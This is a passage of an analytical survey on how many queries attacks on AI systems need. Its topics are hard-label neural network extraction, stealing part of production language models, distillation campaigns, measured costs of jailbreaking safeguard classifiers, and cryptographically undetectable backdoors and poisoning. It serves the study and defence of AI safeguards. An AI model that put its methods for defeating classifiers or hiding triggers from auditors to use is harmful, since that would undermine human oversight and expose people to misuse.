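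Any straight path between two inputs with different labels crosses the classifier's decision boundary, and each query at the midpoint halves the stretch known to contain a crossing. Forty queries narrow it to about a trillionth of its original length. But one point does not show which way the boundary runs. The method in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) finds the direction at right angles to the boundary by running another search for nearly every number in the input. A small colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set, has 3,072 numbers. At 40 queries per search, finding the direction at a single point takes about 123,000 queries, while someone who can see inside the network can get it from one calculation.

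An adversary who only wants to fool an image classifier can make do with a rough direction. Suppose they nudge a boundary point in N random directions and record the label each time. If the surface is flat nearby, they can combine the replies into an estimate whose angle to the true direction has a tangent of about

1.25 × √(d/N)

The estimate is off by about 51 degrees when the number of nudges equals d, the number of values in the image, and by about 32 degrees with four times as many nudges. The number of queries needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to d, unless the adversary can guess in advance which kinds of change matter.

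Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, looked for small changes to large photographs that would make a classifier give a label of the attacker's choice. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the classifier returned probabilities and 2.7 million when it returned only labels. Later label-only methods worked with tens of thousands of queries or fewer, so the 2.7 million figure was due at least as much to the attack method as to the classifier.

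In *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020), Gluch and Urbanke give a lower bound on the number of queries an attack needs. They treat the decision boundary as the outcome of a random process, since the adversary knows neither the training examples nor the random choices made during training. If that process could have produced many different boundaries, the boundary has high entropy, and the adversary needs many queries to locate it precisely. The bound depends on a geometric version of entropy, applied to the regions where the classifier is wrong.

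This resembles the counting bound on yes-or-no questions, and it suggests that unpredictable training can protect a classifier without making it more accurate. But the adversary in this theorem has to find small shifts that make the classifier err on a large enough share of all inputs. An adversary who needs only one misclassified input has an easier task, and the bound does not show how much easier.

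### Three meanings of a copy

Model extraction can mean recovering the parameters themselves, making a copy that agrees with the original on most inputs, or imitating the original's abilities.

Exact recovery is the strictest goal. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) defines a copy as functionally equivalent if, for every possible input, its raw output is the original's multiplied by some fixed positive number. The copy's parameters may differ in ways that do not matter, such as the order of the neurons. A high-agreement copy only has to give the same label on most inputs from a stated distribution. Imitation is looser still, since a company that trains its own model on another model's answers wants similar skills and may not care whether the two agree on any particular question.

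A copy of a classifier can agree with the original on nearly every input and still miss all of its rare failures. If a copy of the bank's faulty filter started blocking at 50,000 dollars, as the policy requires, it would agree with the original on 99.99% of amounts but reproduce none of its 100 failures.

The difficulty of extraction depends on what the model returns for each query. Carlini and colleagues list five levels of feedback, from the label alone to the raw scores for every class, with different amounts of probability information in between. Raw scores change as the input changes, but the label stays the same until the input crosses into another class. According to Chen, Dong and colleagues, the earlier papers on exact recovery all described returning only labels as a defence against it.

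### From labels to weights

That defence failed in 2024 for a kind of network whose neurons use a function called ReLU. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Such a network behaves like one linear formula until some neuron switches on or off, and then like another.

In a simple example, a network has two inputs, x and y, and one neuron, which outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The network adds y to the neuron's output and labels the input "blocked" if the total exceeds 1. The decision boundary is the horizontal line y = 1 where x is negative and the sloping line y = 1 − x where x is positive. A tester who traces this boundary using only the labels finds a bend at x = 0, where the neuron switches on.

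In a larger network, each bend reveals part of a neuron's weights, and two bends from the same neuron in different places are usually enough to recover them all. The bends do not show which side the neuron is active on, so the attacker has to work that out separately. Once the attacker has recovered a whole layer, they can calculate its effect and treat the next layer as if it were the first.

Chen, Dong and colleagues carried out the first label-only recovery, on networks with at most four neurons. One of these had 100,489 parameters, but that figure is misleading as a measure of difficulty, because nearly all of them connected 25,120 inputs to just four neurons. Recovering it took about 107 million queries. The number of queries in their method is roughly proportional to

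d × 2ⁿ × log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of inputs, n the number of neurons and ε the precision of each boundary search. Doubling the inputs from 512 to 1,024 in otherwise identical networks raised the count from 2.7 million to 5.5 million, as the formula predicts. Each extra neuron doubles it as well. Carlini and colleagues describe the method as needing a polynomial number of queries, but 2ⁿ is exponential in the number of neurons. The computation grows faster still, which is why the experiments stopped at four.

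Carlini and colleagues then gave a method that they claimed takes polynomial time and polynomially many queries. They demonstrated its parts on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, and recovered most weights to 18 or more binary digits of precision. They took a vote over many boundary points to decide on which side each neuron was active. If each vote is right only 55% of the time, about 1,000 votes give 99% confidence, for the same reason that repeating a question overcomes noisy replies.

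The demonstration covered only part of a full label-only attack. To save time, the researchers computed slopes from inside the network, and they attacked each layer assuming they already knew all earlier layers perfectly. They also skipped sorting boundary points by neuron, which they estimated would take weeks if done naively. Although the experiment is good evidence that the individual steps work, it gives less reason to think an outsider could combine them.

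### What complete label-only attacks have recovered

Two papers from 2026 carried out more of the attack using labels alone. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, sorted 2,000 boundary points in about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the earlier method. In a network that reads handwritten digits, they used the new method to recover the weights of two layers and part of a third, but had not yet determined on which side each neuron was active. They also recovered the convolutional part of LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s. The new method saves computing time but not queries. Both methods used the same number of queries, about 21 million, on the digit network's first layer.

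Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out every step of the extraction on trained networks from labels. They reused boundary measurements to work out on which side each neuron is active, so that step needed no further queries. On four networks trained to recognise digits or clothing, they recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active.

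| Attack | Target | Parameters in the target | Label queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Dong and colleagues | Two layers of 2 neurons, 32 inputs | 75 | 193,000 |
| Chen, Dong and colleagues | One layer of 4 neurons, 25,120 inputs | 100,489 | 107 million |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Convolutional part of LeNet-5 | about 2,600 | 2.1 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | Four layers of 16 neurons, 784 inputs | 13,546 | 5.3 billion |
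| Ito and colleagues | Six layers of 16 neurons, 784 inputs | 14,090 | 106 billion |

The last two rows show that two extra layers, which added only 544 parameters, multiplied the number of queries by 20. Ito and colleagues used nearly all the queries to collect bends in the boundary, at about 265,000 queries per bend. They collected 20,000 bends for the shallower networks and 400,000 for the deeper ones, but do not claim that these are the smallest numbers that would work.

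Counting bits suggests that better attacks might need far fewer queries. The recovered weights were accurate to roughly 17 binary digits, so the 14,090 parameters amount to about 240,000 bits. A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits, so recovering the parameters takes at least about 72,000 queries. The attack used over a million times as many, mostly to measure hundreds of thousands of surface directions very precisely, and much of the information in those measurements is redundant. The minimum for a feasible attack is somewhere between the two figures, but it is not known where.

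Attacks that use raw scores also need fewer queries than attacks that use only labels. For the same part of LeNet-5, a score-based attack took about 164 million queries, roughly a thirteenth of the label-only figure. The two attacks use different methods, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much the scores help.

### Neurons that almost never switch

All of these attacks depend on observing neurons switch on or off. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025), the same researchers studied neurons that rarely switch. They trained 20-layer networks on images of digits and clothing, fed them random inputs, and identified the neuron in each layer that was on most often and the one that was off most often. The probability that such a neuron would switch fell exponentially with depth. The number of bends an attacker found for a neuron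 was closely proportional to its probability of switching, so the number of queries needed to catch the rarest switches rose exponentially with depth.

A neuron that is always off barely affects the attack because it contributes nothing to the output. One that is always on contributes to every output, but an attacker who never sees it switch cannot recover its weights in the usual way, and leaving it out distorts the estimates for the next layer. In the experiments, collecting more bends reduced this error at first but could not remove it.

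This is a serious objection to the claim that the attack is polynomial, but it does not show that every label-only attack must be exponential. The evidence comes from trained networks and one way of drawing random inputs, and a smarter search might find inputs that switch a neuron when those random inputs did not. Ito and colleagues also proposed a remedy. An always-active neuron passes its sum on unchanged, so its effect merges with the weights of the next layer, and the attacker can recover the combined effect from bends there.

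The later end-to-end attack uses this remedy to recover certain weights that it could not otherwise recover. The remedy was devised for always-active neurons, but the attack did not test it on them, because Ito and colleagues found none in those networks, which had at most six hidden layers. Carlini and colleagues have since added a complete label-only demonstration to their paper. Ito and colleagues point out that its target was an artificial, untrained network with three layers of 32 neurons, whose weights make the hardest step much easier. As of September 2026, the largest trained networks completely recovered from labels alone had about 100 hidden neurons.

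### How far this is from a language model

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 12 million times as many as the largest network in Ito and colleagues' end-to-end attack. At 1,000 queries a second, querying the smaller network would have taken more than three years.

The label-only attacks assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons, can submit any list of numbers as input, and gets replies computed with high precision. They also assume that the network consists mostly of simple ReLU layers. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the first assumption in practice by recovering the layout along with the parameters, but their attack needs raw scores rather than just labels.

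Language models break the other assumptions too. A prompt consists of separate tokens, so a tester cannot keep halving the distance between a blocked prompt and an allowed one. Replies can vary by chance, and a commercial system may combine several models. The published attacks therefore do not give even a rough estimate of how many queries it would take to recover a language model from its refusals. They do show that returning only labels is not in principle enough to protect a model, since researchers who thought it was enough were wrong about small networks.

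### What production language models gave away

Attackers have recovered exact parameters from commercial language models, but only a small part of each model, and they needed more than labels to do it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the final layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than 20 dollars. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token. They also found that the internal state was 1,024 numbers wide for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found the width and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost less than 2,000 dollars.

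The scores revealed the width because a model like Ada computes about 50,000 of them from only 1,024 internal numbers. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only 1,024 independent ways, no matter how many prompts a tester tries.

The attack was cheap because customers could both see the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the score of any token. Together, these features let customers work out scores that the interface would otherwise have hidden. OpenAI then restricted the use of the two features together, and Google also changed its interface. The final layer reveals little about when a model refuses, since that depends mainly on earlier layers. The attack is more useful as a warning that two features that look harmless can leak much more together than either does alone.

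### Imitation on a large scale

A company can acquire another model's abilities without its parameters through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the method also works on a competitor's model through its public interface.

Anthropic (2026), in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported the same month, February 2026, that one campaign had sent more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

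Sixteen million distillation exchanges is far fewer than the 5.3 billion queries that Ito and colleagues used on a network with 13,546 parameters. The difference makes sense because a distillation exchange returns a full text, which may contain a worked solution or a working program, while a label-only attacker gets at most a few bits from each reply. The imitator also only needs to improve an already capable model, while the label-only attacker is trying to recover every weight. The number of exchanges does not show how much the imitating models improved.

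### What a copy reveals about safeguards

An exact copy of a safeguard classifier would make the query budget irrelevant. The adversary could test as many inputs as they liked on their own computers, inspect the weights, and send the operator only an input they already knew would work. Chen, Dong and colleagues mention this use of a functionally equivalent model as a reason someone might attempt extraction despite the great effort it takes. An auditor would gain just as much from a copy, because computing power would then limit the search for failures instead of access.

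A high-agreement copy is less dependable. The tester has to try any failure found on the copy on the original too, although that may take few queries, and searching the copy can't reveal failures that it lacks. The agreement figures also depend heavily on the test inputs. Ito and colleagues compared each copy with its original on 100,000 inputs of random noise and found agreement between 98.5% and 100%. For the copy that never disagreed, the rule of three puts the rate of disagreement below about 3 in 100,000, but only on noise. The test did not measure agreement on pictures of clothing, which the network was meant to classify.

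Neurons that almost never switch between on and off make hidden behaviour particularly hard to find. The copy that Ito and colleagues build with their remedy matches the original only while the neurons that seemed always on or always off stay that way. This hardly matters on ordinary inputs, but a planted trigger could work through a neuron that stays off until a rare feature appears in the input. The copy would then lack the trigger, even though it agreed with the original on every input the attacker tried.

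Distillation reveals still less about safeguards. The imitator can delete the original model's refusals from the collected answers before training on them. Anthropic warns that models made this way may have dangerous abilities without the original's protections. The operator also keeps the separate classifiers that screened the original's traffic, so the imitating model doesn't contain them or show where they fail.

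## Query budgets measured against language-model safeguards

An adversary without a copy of a safeguard has to search for its failures by querying the operator's system. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have published several measurements of how many queries this takes. The figures range from a few dozen messages per success to several hundred thousand, and much of the variation comes from differences in what the testers counted.

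### The public test of Constitutional Classifiers

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its Constitutional Classifiers. Participants had a week to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and showed the participant whether the answer passed.

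Anthropic reports that nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. It judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's jailbreak borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and rework the jailbreak for several questions.

Anthropic reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, but a footnote explains that these figures cover only people who passed at least one question. In total, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours on more than 800,000 chats. The universal jailbreak therefore took either 300,000 or 800,000 chats, depending on whether people who passed no questions count. Anthropic excluded them to see how the system fared against experienced jailbreakers. That is a reasonable aim, but selecting participants by their results understates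 the number of chats per success. Both totals combine many people's attempts, so they don't show how many chats the winner needed. The 339 participants averaged about 900 chats and 11 hours each.

Two conditions made the test easier than real misuse. Participants learned immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In ordinary operation, it could have updated them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

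An earlier prize competition, against a prototype that refused too many harmless requests, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours, but that doesn't show that the prototype was stronger. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at the 2025 rate, once per 3,700 hours on average, 3,000 hours would produce none 44% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues tested the later system for more than 1,700 hours, and no attack drew answers to all eight questions as detailed as an undefended model's. That doesn't show an improvement either, because at the 2025 rate a run of that length would produce no success 63% of the time. By the rule of three, it would take about 11,000 hours without a success to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

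### An automated search with one-bit replies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests AI companies' safeguards by attacking them. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, describes an automated search that received only "flagged" or "not flagged" in response to each query. The search defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries, at a cost of roughly $330, and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with about 800,000 queries, at a cost of roughly $210.

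Those sums cover only the queries. Developing the attack took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The accounts were also exempt from bans, and UK AISI notes that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on standard accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed mitigations aimed at this attack, so the figures describe their systems before those mitigations.

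The attack cost at most a twentieth of a cent per query, so money was hardly a constraint. People working by hand in Anthropic's public test spent 10,000 hours on a similar number of chats. A defence that relies on tiring attackers out does little against a program, which is one reason the institute recommends monitoring across many interactions.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In the summer of 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 prewritten attacks on four companies' flagship models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Each attack combined known techniques and did not adapt to the model's replies. A program put together 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

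The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Every attack was first tried on eight requests in each domain. Those that worked on at least half were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

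Neither group of attacks produced a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each universal jailbreak cost an average of $58 to find for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

In the technical report, the 58 dollars is an average over jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes it as enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the report does not support that, since no attack was universal against Grok 4.5 in biology. Timm and colleagues also estimated more carefully the cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but has to confirm that it is reliable. This estimate is 102 to 206 dollars for Grok and 307 to 581 dollars for Gemini, depending on the domain, again with none found in biology.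 The claim that Gemini "broke for under $300" is therefore true only on the simpler measure.

Which domain looks weakest depends on the measure. The announcement reports a simple average of 24 dollars for Grok in the cyber domain and calls that domain the model's weakest. The more careful estimate, which discounts near-duplicates instead of counting them as separate finds, makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke.

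For the models in which it found no universal jailbreak, FAR.AI reports that finding one, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200. The same figure appears for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it can't be used to rank the models that resisted. It comes from the rule of three and is a lower bound on the average spending of someone who draws from the same pool of attacks. A better way of choosing attacks could cost far less. Against Grok, 77% of the experienced tester's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. All 500 of those attacks failed against Claude and GPT, which is therefore better evidence of strength than the dollar figure.

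FAR.AI's test covers only fixed attacks. It left out adaptive searches like UK AISI's because running them against every model would have cost too much, so a model could pass this test and still fail against such a search. The date of the test also matters. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned to the market on 1 July with a new classifier, after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls. FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a newer version released since then.

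The grading errors could hide jailbreaks. On 600 replies that people had also labelled, FAR.AI's automated grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. In biology it missed a third. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. They can't be spread quite that evenly, since ten biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3 passed the test. But the absence of biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is still weaker evidence than it looks. The labelled replies contained no real jailbreaks of a Claude or GPT model, so the grader's miss rate for those models is unknown.

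### Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Some developers publish curves showing how the attack success rate grows with repeated attempts. Most concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a curve for a 2025 model, measured on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

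| Attempts | Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 | If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured curve flattens because targets differ in difficulty, the same pattern that repeated jailbreak attempts show.

The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that 200 attacks on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A single "attack success rate" for the model would not show these differences. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5, from the same generation as the Claude model that FAR.AI tested, has the best result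 so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against more recent models. In early December 2026, it listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, and Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% and 6.2%. As with Opus 4.5, the rate would be higher for someone who keeps trying.

### Why the counts differ by orders of magnitude

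| Test | What counted as success | Queries per success | Cost of the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan contest attempts | One break | 36 messages | not given |
| FAR.AI, Grok 4.5 | 75% of the requests in a domain | at least 630 | $58 |
| FAR.AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% of the requests in a domain | at least 2,200 | $278 |
| Anthropic's public test | All eight questions with one jailbreak | 300,000 to 800,000 chats | not given |
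| UK AISI, Constitutional Classifiers | A jailbreak that carried over to new questions | 660,000 | $330 |
| UK AISI, GPT-5 input classifier | A jailbreak that carried over to new questions | 800,000 | $210 |

The FAR.AI query counts are minimums. Each count is the 40,000 queries in the first round of random attacks on a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, and excludes the later rounds. Even so, the counts show that an attack can take more queries but cost less money. Breaking Gemini cost slightly more than defeating GPT-5's input classifier, although the attack on the classifier took a few hundred times as many queries.

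Gray Swan counted 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages, or about one per 36 messages. A break that works for one request may not work for the next, so a model can occasionally fail on single attempts without having a universal jailbreak that a large test can find.

Anthropic sent 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without separate classifiers. When the model had only its trained refusals, 86% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%, which raised the average number of prompts per success from about 1.2 to 23. The subject of the request also matters, because developers protect some subjects much more heavily than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's testing, Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

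The query count depends on the grader's threshold for harm, as it did in Cunningham and colleagues' tests, and on whether anyone checks that the answers are correct. FAR.AI's graders checked that answers were specific and relevant but did not directly assess their accuracy, so some of its jailbreaks may have produced detailed instructions that would not work.

Counting only successful searches understates how many queries an attacker needs. Suppose an attacker succeeds on half of all requests, using 20 queries on average, and gives up on the rest after 60. Counting only the successful searches gives 20 queries per success, but there is also one failed search for each success, so the attacker uses 80. The gap widens as the safeguard improves. If only one search in ten succeeded, the average for successful searches could stay at 20 while the total per success rose to 560.

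The effort an attack takes depends partly on skill the attacker developed beforehand. FAR.AI's dollar figures assume an attacker who already has its toolkit, and UK AISI's leave out months of research. Neither group estimated the cost of that earlier work. In Gray Swan's contest data, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants achieved any break, although the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. Some of the others may have given up early, but an average over all participants is clearly a poor guide to how many messages an expert or a novice needs.

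A shared way of describing jailbreaks would help with some of these problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a severity scale in November 2026, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The scale grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. But a jailbreak that is easy to deploy may have been very hard to find, so testers would still need to report separately how many queries it took to find.

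The best-known low figure in this field comes from a 2023 claim that an attacker can jailbreak a language model in about twenty queries. It isn't comparable with the figures in the table because the attack worked on one request at a time, targeted models that relied mainly on trained refusal, and used another language model to judge the result. Twenty was also an average over successful searches only. Multiplying it by eight would not give the number of queries needed to beat Anthropic's eight-question test, because eight separate jailbreaks do not make a universal one and the attack never had to get past a classifier like the one Anthropic tested.

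## Failures that no feasible number of queries finds

The query counts measured so far all concern failures that a search could reach. But a model can behave normally on almost every input and misbehave only on a trigger. Suppose a bank's loan classifier approves any application containing one particular string of 20 random letters, so that a customer who knows the string needs only one application to get approved. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings, and a tester trying a billion a second would need about 600 billion years to try them all.

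### A trigger that is rare in testing and common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) formally defines such a model. The model contains a hidden switch that is on for trigger inputs and off for all others, and while the switch is off, the model's replies are identical to a safe model's. The switch is on for at most a fraction ε of inputs in testing and at least a fraction δ in real use, where δ is larger than ε. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that engineers rarely test in snow but someone then drives only in a snowy region.

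Let L be the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The unsafe model's risk in use then exceeds the safe model's by at least δL.

Consider a tester who draws m inputs at random from the test distribution. By the detection formula for rare failures, all of them miss the trigger with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. The replies then look the same whether the model is safe or unsafe, so the tester has to give the same estimate of the risk for both and must be wrong about at least one. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, the average error for one of the two models is at least

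(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the trigger occurs once in a billion test inputs but in 1% of real use, and that the unsafe model always does harm on it and never otherwise. A million random test queries have a 99.9% chance of missing it, and the bound gives a minimum error of about 0.25 percentage points. The true minimum is about twice that, because after a test with no harmful replies the safest estimate of the risk is 0.5%, which is half a point off whether the model is safe or unsafe. A tester who instead reports zero risk is right about the safe model but misses 10,000 harmful replies per million in real use of the unsafe one.

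### Why choosing queries cleverly does not help

Random testing is a weak method, since a tester who thinks of snow can choose to test the car in snow. Srivastava's second bound therefore covers adaptive querying. It uses a hash function, which assigns each input a random-looking number between 0 and 1. An input is a trigger if its number is below ε, so the triggers have no pattern that a tester could exploit.

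Before the first query, every input has a chance of ε of being a trigger. If the tester tries one and it misses, they learn that this input's number is at least ε. The other inputs' numbers are independent of it, so each untried input still has a chance of ε. The same is true after the second miss and after the thousandth. However the tester picks the next new input, it hits with probability ε, and the chance that at least one of m queries hits is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

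P(at least one hit) ≤ mε

A million queries have a 0.1% chance of hitting a one-in-a-billion trigger. In the other 99.9% of cases, the tester sees the same results a safe model would have produced. An even chance of a hit would take at least 500 million queries. As in Angluin's search for a single secret string, each miss rules out only the input that was tried.

The independence has to hold for all m queries together. If it held only between pairs of inputs, a tester might combine several misses to predict the next number. Srivastava gets this independence from a polynomial with m random coefficients, because knowing any m − 1 of its values doesn't help predict the next one. A trigger that withstands a million queries therefore needs a million secret coefficients, which is few compared with the billions of weights in a large language model.

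The bound on the error in the estimated risk is much weaker than the one for random testing:

(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

With the same ε, m and L, this is about a quarter of a billionth. A tester who declared the model safe without sending any queries would be wrong by about a billionth on average. The trigger is hard to find but does little damage, because whatever inputs users send, on average only a share ε of them are triggers. Srivastava concludes that the hash construction can't make the trigger more common in use than in testing, and that such a gap needs a cryptographic assumption.

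### What the gap requires

In Srivastava's cryptographic version, an input has two parts, x and π, and is a trigger if f(π) = x. The function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret, which the users have and the tester lacks. Users can therefore make every input a trigger, while a random test input is a trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of each part in bits. The tester must also be unable to compute f, because otherwise they could pick any π and compute the matching x.

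The proof's assumption about f is too weak, because a function can be hard to reverse in general and still have a few predictable values. In RSA, a standard example of such a function, 1 always encrypts to 1, so a tester who submits the pair (1, 1) activates the trigger without knowing the key. The proof requires a function for which someone without the key cannot produce even one valid pair.

A gap between testing and use can also arise without cryptography. The average share of ε holds only if users' inputs are independent of where the triggers are. Customers who know the bank's 20-letter string can deliberately include it, so the trigger can be common in their inputs even though a black-box tester has practically no chance of finding it. Cryptography matters more when the tester can also read the model's weights, because they might otherwise find the string stored there.

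### Backdoors that queries cannot detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor in it, which lets anyone with a secret key change an application slightly and get the decision they want. The company could then sell customers a service that adjusts a few digits of the loan amount.

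Such a backdoor is black-box undetectable if no feasible program that can only send queries can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. A program is feasible if its running time, and therefore its number of queries, grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter n. The program answers "backdoored" or "clean", and the difference between the two classifiers in the probability that it answers "backdoored" must shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

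The construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature on a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer specified in the signed part. Otherwise, it behaves like the original classifier.

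Suppose an audit program could tell the two classifiers apart. They give the same reply to every input without a valid signature, so the program must submit an input that contains one. Anyone could then forge a signature by building the backdoored classifier from the public key, running the audit program on it and copying the signature from that input. The audit is therefore infeasible if forgery is, however the program chooses its queries and even if the auditor knows exactly how the company builds its backdoors. This conclusion rests on the assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it.

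Reading the weights may reveal the signature check, but it does not help anyone find a trigger, because the weights contain only the public key. An auditor who obtains some triggered inputs, perhaps after an incident, still cannot make a new one, though one example would be enough if the trigger were the 20-letter string.

Goldwasser and colleagues also planted backdoors that no feasible program can detect, even from the full weights and training data, but only in two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. The trainer follows the prescribed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that for one of these two kinds of network, someone without the backdoor's key can efficiently find stronger manipulated inputs than the key provides, so having the key gives no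 real advantage.

### Failures with neighbours

These bounds describe worst cases, and Srivastava notes that they do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers. The snow example does not fit the adaptive bound, because snowy roads resemble one another, so a tester who sees a car handle light snow badly has a reason to try heavier snow. Language models can also give such clues. In Angell and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing one request exposed a failure that repeating the original wording would almost never have shown.

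Planted triggers often have some structure too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt makes almost no difference, so a tester doesn't have to search over positions. If the trigger depended on a hash of the whole prompt, moving one word would almost always switch it off.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, used a model's internal states to look for prompts that resemble a hidden trigger. They trained a language model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They trained a clean model to copy its internal states on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two models' internal states still differed. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter stood out by about six standard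 deviations, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series by almost three. The model did not quote Voldemort in response to such near misses in their tests, so a black-box tester would have seen nothing unusual.

This method does little to help find a password or an exact string of characters, because no prompts with a similar meaning lead to it. The study also provides only indirect evidence about natural failures, since researchers had planted most of the behaviours in it.

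### Whether a language model can carry such a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of such examples cannot install a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct. The poisoned model has to learn the rule from the examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the poisoned model doesn't learn it either, and the attack fails.

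Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under the first secret rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one particular position was at least 512. The second rule used a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights. The attacker trained a model to misbehave on triggers, and the defender trained one to recognise triggers from the same number of examples. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

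| Secret rule | Attacker's model, training inputs | Attacker's model, new inputs | Defender's model, new inputs |
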